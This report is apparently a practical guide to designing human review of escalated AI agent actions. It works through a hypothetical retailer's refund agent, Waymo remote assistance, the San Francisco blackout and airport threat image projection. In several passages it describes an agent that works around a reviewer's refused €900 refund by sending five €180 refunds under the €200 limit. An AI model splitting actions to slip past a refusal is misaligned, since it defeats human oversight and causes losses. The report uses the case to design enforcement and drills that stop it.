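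*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Those approvals may not have been careless, since the number of changes that developers later reversed grew more slowly than the total number of changes.

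Quantitative evidence on reviewer fatigue seems limited even in security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of fatigue as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift, but the evidence it cites for such a fall consists of analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports. *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance, even though false alarm rates often exceed 95%.

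The retailer has to measure how its own reviewers perform at different loads, because none of these studies provides a curve it can copy. The drop among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts doesn't provide one either, since it compares different people.

### Whether a busy team should escalate less

If long queues delay urgent cases and tired reviewers miss errors, it seems sensible to escalate less when the team is busy, as Wang and Rachev recommend. They are probably right for a surge that lasts an hour, because the cases no longer escalated are the ones where review helps least.

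The retailer may never notice that its team is too small. A growing backlog would reveal the understaffing, but a bar that rises with the backlog hides it. If the agent's work doubles to 2,000 actions an hour and the bar rises to keep escalations at 40, another 40 cases an hour that the old bar would have sent to reviewers now go through automatically. If the agent gets 15% of them wrong at €100 each, reviewers who catch 90% of errors would have prevented €540 in losses an hour. Four more reviewers would cost about €240 an hour. The retailer therefore loses €300 an hour by not hiring them, while the manager still sees 40 escalations an hour and a five-minute wait.

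Temporary exceptions also tend to stay. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular method of attack.

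Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation is that someone has the job of adding an exclusion when the noise appears, but not of removing it later. A threshold that a manager relaxes during a busy December could easily stay relaxed for the same reason.

The retailer can still let the escalation threshold move if it sets a maximum in advance and always applies the fixed triggers, such as a new recipient for a refund. It should count the cases it didn't escalate but would have on a quiet day, have someone check a sample of them later, and give every manual change to the threshold an expiry date. If the threshold reaches its maximum every afternoon, the retailer needs a different remedy.

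### Reducing the load without hiding the risk

The table shows what else the retailer could do if four reviewers are receiving 50 cases an hour.

| Response | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent to 800 actions an hour | 40 cases an hour | Customers wait longer, even for routine refunds |
| Add a fifth reviewer | Capacity rises to 60, so reviewers are busy 83% of the time | The retailer has to pay and train them |
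| Decide 15 cases with the same cause as one batch, in 15 minutes | The work of 38 cases an hour | One wrong decision affects all 15 customers |
| Stop the agent from sending refunds to new cards, which account for 10 of the cases | 40 cases an hour | Customers lose the option, or other staff have to handle it |

Slowing or pausing the agent works immediately, so it suits a sudden surge in escalations, whereas a new reviewer may need weeks of training. Pausing only low-priority work, such as updating marketing preferences, would annoy fewer customers than slowing everything, but it helps only if that work produces escalations. Batching suits cases that raise the same question, such as refunds for one late delivery. The request should list any cases that differ from the rest so the reviewer can remove them from the batch.

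When the retailer no longer knows how well the agent handles a task, the best response is to narrow what the agent may do. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes allowing automated decisions only where recent audits support them and analysts have enough capacity, with people reviewing the rest. It found that delays in learning the true outcome could rule out automation that would otherwise be possible. A retailer that learns of stolen refunds six weeks later has this problem, because its latest complete figures show how the agent performed six weeks ago.

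Audits also take reviewers' time. But in the same study, more auditing didn't always mean more work overall, presumably because better evidence can justify automating more cases.

### A limit on each person's load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, proposes that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer over a fixed period, based on the level of risk. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The report also supports automating low-risk, reversible actions, but it does not list relaxing the rules for riskier actions as a response to overload.

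Separate limits for different levels of risk matter because cases take different amounts of time. Four reviewers can judge 48 cases an hour if each case takes five minutes. But if they receive 30 refunds that take five minutes each and ten account changes that take 15, those 40 cases add up to five hours of work each hour, and four reviewers can do only four.

Reid and colleagues suggest tracking six indicators. The age of the approval queue shows delay, and the escalation rate shows how much of its work the agent is passing on. Approvals per hour and time spent per case can reveal rushing, though the mammogram readers sped up without missing more cancers. The override rate is as ambiguous here as elsewhere. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is the most direct measure of whether they are still judging cases properly. A sudden rise in any kind of escalation deserves investigation,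 because someone could be exploiting the high volume to get a harmful request approved.

Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own limit. The retailer could plant the same kinds of error at several caseloads and choose the highest one at which reviewers still catch the 90% on which its threshold is based. If they catch 90% at nine cases an hour each but only 70% at 12, the team's capacity is 36 cases an hour rather than 48, and escalating 4% of the agent's actions already overloads it.

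## What happens after a case is escalated

Limiting a reviewer to nine cases an hour gives them time to think, but the rest of the escalation pathway determines whether they have the evidence they need and the power to act on it. Driverless cars are an unusually well-documented example, because the companies have had to describe their pathways to regulators and a US senator, and because one pathway failed in public in December 2025.

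### How a driverless car asks for help

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and employs remote assistants to answer queries from the cars. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaches roadworks with unusually arranged cones, and its software sends a remote assistant a query about which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

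The car does all the driving while it waits for an answer. If a worker moves the cones first, the car can go ahead without one. Waymo wrote in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. The car can also reject advice or delay following it, as one did when a cyclist was about to enter the path an assistant had suggested.

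A safety driver has a much harder job than a remote assistant, who doesn't monitor any car between requests. The safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road for hours, and has to notice a problem that the software may have missed, then steer or brake before the car hits something.

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Nobody could supervise 43 cars as a safety driver does, but one person can answer questions from that many cars if the questions are rare. At 30 seconds per answer, an assistant could give 120 answers an hour, or just under three per car. Waymo says the average wait is "a matter of seconds". The staffing may have changed since then, as Waymo's weekly rides have grown from 400,000 to more than half a million (Sataua, *Waymo says its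 robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, criticises the arrangement. Its strongest criticism is that all seven companies Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Without that number and the longest waits, outsiders can't work out whether 70 people are enough. The report also objects to connection delays, which are longer for the half of Waymo's assistants who work in the Philippines. But Waymo's median one-way delay from there is a quarter of a second, which would matter a lot to someone steering remotely and much less to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question.

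### Giving the case to someone who can judge it

If a €900 refund goes to a shared inbox, five people can each assume that someone else is handling it. Waymo avoids this by matching each request to one available assistant certified for that type of request. The retailer's cases take longer, so each should list the person who has to decide and a deputy who takes over if that person is away.

The decision owner needs to see the proposed action, the evidence, the options and the reason the agent escalated. If the reason is missing, a reviewer may confirm that the order exists when the agent escalated because of a new card. If the evidence is missing, the reviewer can only judge how convincing the summary sounds. For example, the summary "Loyal customer reports that a €900 laptop never arrived. Refund?" may be accurate but omit that somebody changed the account's email address two days earlier.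 Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed.

Sending every log would make the email change just as easy to miss. AWS recommends putting the key facts first and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

A remote assistant can give a wrong answer even with a clear question and a live video feed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these findings as preliminary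 and doesn't yet give a cause. The assistant was in Michigan, so a connection to the Philippines can't explain the mistake.

The assistant's one-word answer decided what the car did in Austin, and Markey's office takes the incident as reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is fair for this kind of question. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors, but it requests help with a bus because its own system hasn't resolved the question, so it may have little to check the answer against. Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggesting that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it requests help.

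A wrong "No" put children at risk, while a wrong "Yes" would only have held up an empty car until the bus left. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop like this one, or have the car wait for the bus to leave.

### Whether to show the AI's recommendation

A reviewer has to see that a customer wants €900. They don't have to see that the agent thinks the retailer should pay.

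AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning. A reviewer who reads it may find that the agent misread the refund policy or relied on a fact that isn't in the record. A good recommendation also saves time, which matters to a team with five minutes per case. Sometimes the reviewer's task is to approve the recommendation itself, so it has to be shown. May Mobility's letter to Markey, for example, describes remote staff who approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes.

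The main argument against showing reviewers the AI's view first is anchoring, since people who see it before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Anthropic withheld Claude Code's explanations from the model that checks its actions because of a similar risk.

Suppose the retailer's agent is right on 98% of all refunds but only 70% of the ones it escalates because it is unsure. A reviewer who has learned to expect 98% accuracy will trust the agent far too much, because they mostly see the cases where its advice is worst.

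The retailer can get most of the benefit of both designs by showing the agent's recommendation only after the reviewer has seen the request and the evidence and answered a factual question, such as "Did the account holder send this?" Disagreeing with the recommendation should not require a longer explanation than agreeing with it. This sequence takes more time, so it suits large or irreversible actions better than routine ones. The retailer should compare the two designs on its own planted errors before adopting either everywhere.

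### Deadlines and safe states

If a case has no deadline and its reviewer is on holiday, the agent may wait indefinitely. Approving the action by default when a deadline passes is worse, because it removes human review on the busiest days, when reviewers are most likely to miss deadlines. AWS advises passing an overdue case to a second reviewer or a manager, or defaulting to a safe action, usually blocking the operation.

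Blocking until a person answers isn't always safe. If a customer reports that a thief has taken over their account, an agent that does nothing for four hours leaves the thief in control for that time. It should freeze the account immediately, which staff can easily reverse, and then ask a person what to do next. Each type of case therefore needs its own safe state, meaning something the system can do, or keep doing, without serious harm until somebody answers.

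Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if no remote assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But a car with a working connection can still get no answer, and if it is waiting at a junction, it may block other traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could proceed, and waited for the answer.

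The times below come from Waymo's January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission and from the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals have lost power, but Waymo's cars are coping |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation fire behind the power cut and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
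| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 17:28 | City staff phone Waymo to have the car moved |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff phone again about the ambulance |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

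The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The mayor then contacted the company directly. A similar but smaller incident had happened in the city in June 2025, when it took a text from the mayor to get an effective response.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, both report the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could stop several times. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

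Waymo has confirmed reports that requests came in faster than its remote staff could handle them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

Waymo usually describes remote assistance as advice that the car can do without. But when a car waited for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, the assistant was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the car didn't move until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. An average of three questions per car per hour doesn't show how many assistants are needed when hundreds of cars send the same question at once.

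Answering the questions one at a time may not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend rides, which supports this view.

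Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals spike. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said cars that had been notified of a blackout wouldn't need to ask at dark signals at all, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also said at the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training, set up a way to prioritize urgent problems and improved its staffing for major incidents. It didn't say how many people it had added.

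Marking the region is the most useful of these changes because one person's decision replaces hundreds of identical answers. It removes a check on each crossing, but the cars had already shown that they could usually handle dark signals, and the checks were blocking junctions.

However, the change applies only to power cuts. An earthquake could raise questions about rubble, closed bridges and evacuation routes all at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. Under a 2024 state law, companies had until July 2026 to ensure that emergency crews using the hotline could reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

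### Powers, specialists and enforcement

Reviewers need powers that fit the problems they are likely to find. AWS's service for building agents offers two kinds of approval. In "user confirmation", a person sees the exact action and answers yes or no. In "return of control", the agent hands the action to the organisation's own software, which can let the person change it before it is carried out. If a reviewer can only answer yes or no and thinks a €900 claim deserves €450, they have to overpay the customer or refuse the claim.

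Reviewers should also be able to pause a type of action. A reviewer who notices twenty claims with identical wording should be able to stop the agent from paying any more of them, instead of refusing each one individually. Reviewers may also be the first to see that a rule is missing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that recognises the need for human approval only after its agent processes a four-figure refund.

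Some cases need a specialist, and a reviewer who can't reach one has to guess. Waymo sends collisions, contact with the police and other complex events to a senior team based in the United States. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a student crossing a street in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The senior team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, although by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. When the retailer passes a case to a specialist, it should send the whole file and keep the original deadline so that the customer's wait doesn't start again.

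The reviewer's decision then has to control what the system does. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which ties the decision to the software that carries out the action. Suppose a reviewer refuses a €900 refund and the refusal reaches the agent only as a message. The agent might work around the refusal by sending five refunds of €180, each below the €200 limit. To prevent this, the payment system should reject any further refund on that order until a person reopens the case.

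*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that enforcing rules through software is more effective than only giving agents instructions. New teams of AI coding agents received the working rules that earlier teams had developed. They scored 34.6% for correct behaviour when they had the rules only as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The scores were low either way, and the experiment tested rules for teamwork rather than human refusals, so it doesn't show how often an agent would ignore a reviewer.

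An approval should cover one amount, one recipient and a limited time. AWS warns against blanket approvals for all future actions of a given type, because they remove human oversight from every one of those actions. The system should also check that the facts still hold before it acts, as the Waymo car did when it waited for the cyclist. If another employee has refunded the laptop during the four-hour wait, the approval should lapse.

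### A complete escalation message

The invented message below reaches a reviewer at the retailer on a Thursday morning.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision owner | Marta Ruiz, payments team. Deputy: Jonas Weber |
| Deadline | 14:10. After that, the case goes to Weber and the money stays on hold |
| Request | Refund €900 for a laptop that the customer says never arrived. Send the money to a card ending in 4471, because the bank has cancelled the card that paid |
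| Reason for escalating | The amount is above €200, and the new card did not make the payment |
| Evidence | The customer's full message. The courier's photo of the parcel at the door on Monday. A change of email address on Tuesday, which another reviewer approved. The same phone number since 2022. No refund claims in four years |
| Unknown | Whether the account holder sent the message, and whether the bank cancelled the card |
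| Meanwhile | The agent holds the money and blocks other changes to the account. It has told the customer to expect an answer by 14:10 |
| Question to answer first | Did the account holder send this request? |
| Options | Refund all or part to the original card. Refund all or part to the new card, after confirming the request by phone. Refuse. Freeze the account and pass the case to a fraud specialist. Something else |
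| Agent's recommendation | Appears after Ruiz answers the question |

Ruiz can open the courier's photo and the account history from the message. The photo shows that a parcel arrived, but not who took it in, so it doesn't settle whether the claim is honest. Because the email address on the account changed recently, she rings the account holder on the number that has been there since 2022 instead of replying to the new address. The account holder says that the laptop arrived on Monday and that they haven't asked for a refund.

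Ruiz answers "No" to the question and then sees the agent's recommendation, which is to pay the full amount to the new card because the customer has made no claims in four years. But that is the account holder's history, and the retailer can't use it to tell who sent the message. Ruiz freezes the account.

The payment system cancels the €900 refund and, whatever the agent tries, rejects any new one until the fraud specialist lifts the freeze. The specialist receives the same file with Ruiz's note of the phone call and restores the old email address. If nobody had answered the phone, the option to pay the new card would have stayed locked, and Ruiz could have kept the money on hold and called again before 14:10.

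## Testing escalation on edge cases and revising it

The €900 refund didn't go through because the agent escalated it, Ruiz judged it correctly, and the freeze held. But two days earlier, another reviewer had approved the thief's change of email address. One good outcome doesn't show how often each part works, so the retailer needs to test each one separately.

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
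|---|---|---|
| Does the agent escalate the right cases? | Run it on edge cases with known answers, and recheck a random sample of cases it handled alone | The agent pays a thief without asking anyone |
| Do reviewers judge those cases correctly? | Plant known errors and replay near misses in the ordinary queue | A reviewer approves a thief's request |
| Does the pathway work under load? | Hold a drill in which a refusal has to stop a payment | The screen shows a refusal, but the money leaves |

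If the retailer counts only stolen refunds, it can't tell whether the refund limit or the reviewers failed. Lowering the limit won't help if reviewers already see the thefts and approve them.

### Building a set of edge cases

An edge case is a rare or unusual case near or beyond the limits of what the system was built and tested for. Ordinary samples contain few of them. Jarmak gives the example of work that is 95% routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%.

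Testing 40 of each kind avoids this, but the results then need reweighting to match the real mix. If the agent escalates 2 of the 40 routine cases, 30 of the borderline ones and 36 of the defective ones, it escalates 57% of the test set but would escalate only about 9% of real work (0.95 × 5% + 0.03 × 75% + 0.02 × 90%).

Past incidents and near misses are the obvious first source of test cases, although they include only the problems that somebody noticed. Another good source is disagreement between reviewers, which the retailer can find by giving the same cases to two reviewers separately and keeping the ones they decide differently. Sometimes reviewers disagree because the rule is at fault. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes airport security officers who disagreed about whether to let through bowling balls and purses with handles shaped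 like brass knuckles.

Incident reports don't contain cases such as a new payment method or the first product recall, so someone has to invent them, using the limits of the agent's training data as a guide. The test set also needs fresh cases from current work. Gan and Gan point out that a falling score on these fresh cases can show that the work has drifted beyond what an automated checker can handle, before anyone has declared a failure.

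Overseers should write some of the test cases, because they see customers' tricks every day. Ruiz could work out how the thief could have avoided a reviewer altogether.

Two experienced people should then label each case independently, with plenty of time and without seeing what the agent did. The set must include cases that the agent should handle alone, or an agent that escalates everything will get a perfect score. The retailer should also withhold some cases from the engineers who adjust the agent, so that they can't tune it to the test.

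### Checking what nobody escalated

A set of edge cases includes only the problems somebody thought of. The retailer can find others by rechecking a random sample of the refunds the agent paid on its own.

Suppose the retailer checks 300 cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 cases without a serious error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For any sample without serious errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the 95% upper limit on the rate.

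If a sample of 300 cases contains no serious errors, the agent's serious-error rate could still be just under 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 960 actions an hour on its own would make, on average, more than 70 serious errors in an eight-hour day. If the sample contains even one serious error, the upper limit on that rate rises to about 1.6%. Checking the sample takes 25 hours at five minutes per case.

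The retailer can separately review refunds just below the €200 limit, where a mistake costs more. It shouldn't add them to the random sample, because the sample would then no longer represent the agent's work as a whole.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used a system called threat image projection to test security staff with planted errors for more than twenty years. *Airport Passenger Screening* reports that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wasn't yet using it in 2003 but planned to activate it fully.

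The airport screening system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other threat to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The fakes counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets and provide feedback that real threats almost never do. At many European airports, screeners who detect too few fakes have to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

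*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some images are easier than others. After about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, provided the average detection rate was below 90%. The paper strongly recommends at least 80% when a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching that level took 214 images on average, but 324 in the last six months, because most screeners were by then scoring close to the maximum. They may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the images.

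The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found the items in 79% of 1,184 tests. Screeners who were better at finding the fakes were also better at finding the real items, but detection rates were higher for the fakes. The airport can therefore use scores on the fakes to compare screeners and track changes, but a screener who scores 90% won't necessarily catch 90% of real weapons.

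Unrealistic images may explain part of this gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of 600 images had a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie in plain view on top of a small purse.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same researchers (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this matters by having 83 other screeners search the images. Fakes that lay at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Excluding simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by about ten points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. The retailer should likewise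 plant errors in complicated cases with long histories, and also remove anything that gives a fake away.

A testing programme can also lapse. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results for 2013. TSA said that incompatible software had forced it to turn off the fake threat images for long periods during a move to new X-ray machines. GAO later reported that TSA issued new procedures in October 2016 for using the system and submitting results.

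TSA also tests officers by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When it hired outsiders to repeat these tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than they had with local testers. TSA suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. The retailer should therefore have someone outside the review team plant its errors. It should also set an alert that goes off if the planting stops.

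### Normal load compared with enough time

Planting errors can show how a heavy workload affects people's ability to catch them. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The rate fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on.

Reid and colleagues recommend putting synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval queue. Whoever builds a synthetic failure already knows the right answer, but for a case from the records, someone with enough time and resources has to work it out first. The organisation then compares these answers with what reviewers decide under normal load to see which kinds of known failure the reviewers miss.

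The retailer could also give the same cases, without a time limit, to other reviewers of similar experience. In the invented results below, reviewers should have refused every claim.

| Type of claim | Refused under normal load | Refused without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Second claim for the same order | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Altered photo of a damaged product | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Claim outside the refund policy | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

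Reviewers need more time for photos, but more time barely helps with claims outside the policy. For those claims, the retailer should check whether reviewers understand the policy and can see the facts they need to apply it.

A planted case must never have real effects. As with the planted commands in Claude Code, the retailer's payment system should discard a planted refund even if a reviewer approves it.

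### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 17 of 20 planted requests from thieves. Their measured catch rate is 85%, but with only 20 cases the true rate could be much higher or lower. The table shows how the range of plausible rates narrows in larger tests.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
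| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

The retailer based its escalation threshold on reviewers catching 90% of errors, and only the largest of these tests would show that they catch fewer. The threshold would hardly change with the catch rate, falling from 0.95 if reviewers catch 95% of errors to 0.92 if they catch 64%. But reviewers who catch 64% miss about seven times as many errors as those who catch 95%.

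Testing each reviewer on many cases takes time. Four reviewers who judge nine cases an hour each get through 288 in an eight-hour day. If 3% of those are planted test cases, each reviewer sees about two a day and needs more than nine weeks to reach 100. By pooling the results, the retailer can judge the team much sooner than it can judge any one reviewer.

A catch rate also says nothing about false alarms, and a reviewer can raise it by refusing more of everything. The test therefore needs clean cases too. The sensitivity index *d′* combines the two rates to measure how well a reviewer tells bad cases from good ones:

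*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is about 1.64. A reviewer who refuses good and bad cases equally often has a *d′* of 0.

One reviewer might catch 85% of errors and reject 5% of good cases, which gives a *d′* of 2.68. Another might catch 95% of errors but reject 20% of good cases, which gives 2.49. The second reviewer catches more errors by being more suspicious, but is slightly worse at telling errors from good cases.

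Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25 if reviewers catch half of the errors and refuse 5% of the clean cases. The 95% interval then extends about 0.5 either way, which is far too wide to separate these two reviewers. Increasing the number of clean cases to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare. The retailer can easily add clean cases because it has plenty of good refunds to check and reuse.

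### Drills in which a refusal has to work

Reviewers can judge every case correctly and still fail to stop anything if they lack working controls. Reid and colleagues want them to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, undo staged actions and force a switch to manual work. Reviewers can be sure that these controls work only by using them.

Jarmak recommends testing an approval gate with a failure experiment. The retailer would try to get a refused payment through. It can start on a copy of the payment system with test accounts, then repeat the test on the live system with a small payment to its own card.

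The drill should also simulate a rush in which sixty customers ask about the same late delivery within ten minutes, while one reviewer is away and the courier's records are unavailable. During the rush, a reviewer refuses a €900 test refund, and the test agent then tries to send the same amount as five refunds of €180.

An observer checks the payment records rather than the review screen. The retailer passes the test only if no money has moved, the absent reviewer's cases have reached a deputy on time, and an urgent request to freeze an account hasn't waited behind the sixty delivery questions. Waymo's staff faced a similar rush of requests during San Francisco's power cut.

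Reid and colleagues also suggest introducing faults, such as corrupted outputs, late responses and tools that contradict each other, to see whether the system contains them or makes them worse. Afterwards, reviewers can try to work out what happened and where they could have intervened. If they can't do this with the records available, they probably couldn't have done it under time pressure.

### Objections to planting errors

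The airport studies support the objection that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A catch rate from planted errors is therefore probably too high, and it covers only the kinds of error that somebody planted. The retailer can reduce the problem by replaying real thefts that reviewers missed, with the names and amounts changed. It should still recheck a sample of approved cases, just as airports still need to send people through with real prohibited items.

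Planting errors may also make people more alert. At airports this is partly the aim, but the results then show how reviewers perform when they expect to find something. If the retailer tests for one week a year, it will learn how reviewers perform in that week. Planting a few errors all year round makes the test conditions the same as the working conditions. Buser and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake.

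Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. They acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The retailer has a good statistical reason not to do the same, since a reviewer who catches 17 of 20 errors may be no worse than one who catches 19.

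The retailer should tell reviewers that it plants errors and what it does with the results, and it should tell them soon after each decision whether they were right. This openness may also improve their work. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested several standard ways to improve the work of people drawing boxes around objects in images. The only one that helped was including visible test questions that gave them regular feedback on their accuracy.

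People may also learn to recognise the test. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that lets online workers share information to identify planted questions. It works because the set of planted questions is limited. Checco and colleagues found that workers who used it spent more time on the planted questions but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. Reviewers with a bonus at stake might behave less well. The retailer should keep writing new cases and retire the ones that nearly everyone catches.

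### Revising one rule at a time

Test results are useful only if somebody acts on them, so the manager who owns the threshold should go through the overrides and misses each month with a few reviewers. An override may reveal a mistake that the agent keeps making, or a reviewer who is too suspicious. A miss may mean that the test case was unrealistically difficult, so TSA reassesses images that officers often miss.

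The manager should then change one rule, record why, and retest on both old and new cases. The old cases show whether the change broke something that used to work, and the new ones show whether it solves the general problem or only the example that prompted it.

Reviewers also need to learn what changed. At nine of the ten airports GAO contacted, officers learned about some new procedures by reading a notice in a binder and signing it. Officers said this didn't ensure they understood how to apply the change at the checkpoint. Training staff at six airports also found it hard to keep officers up to date with frequent changes.

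### One cycle with the refund agent

The following example uses invented figures. At the monthly review, the fraud specialist asks Ruiz how the thief could have avoided a reviewer. Ruiz suggests asking for €180 in store credit. The amount is below the €200 limit and store credit doesn't involve a new card, so no fixed trigger applies. The engineers try ten versions of this request on a test copy of the agent, and it approves nine of them.

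The retailer then checks last month's records. The agent paid 240 store-credit refunds within 14 days of a change of email address, and 12 of them, averaging €150, went to thieves. Eleven of those 12 were among the 160 refunds paid within seven days of the change. The table compares two possible rules for sending these refunds to a person, at €5 per review.

| Time since the email change | Reviews a month | Thefts among them | Loss prevented per review at an 85% catch rate | At a 64% catch rate |
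|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 days | 240 | 12 | €6.38 | €4.80 |
| Up to 7 days | 160 | 11 | €8.77 | €6.60 |

Both rules are worthwhile if reviewers catch 85% of thieves, as they did in the planted test. But the test's 95% interval extends down to 64%, and at that rate the 14-day rule costs slightly more than it saves. The manager chooses the seven-day rule after checking that the team can take on about one more case an hour.

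The manager also wants to lower the refund limit to €150. If both changes started together and thefts fell, nobody could tell which one had worked, so the limit stays at €200 for now. The manager records the old and new rules, the reason, the figures, who approved the change and when to check the results.

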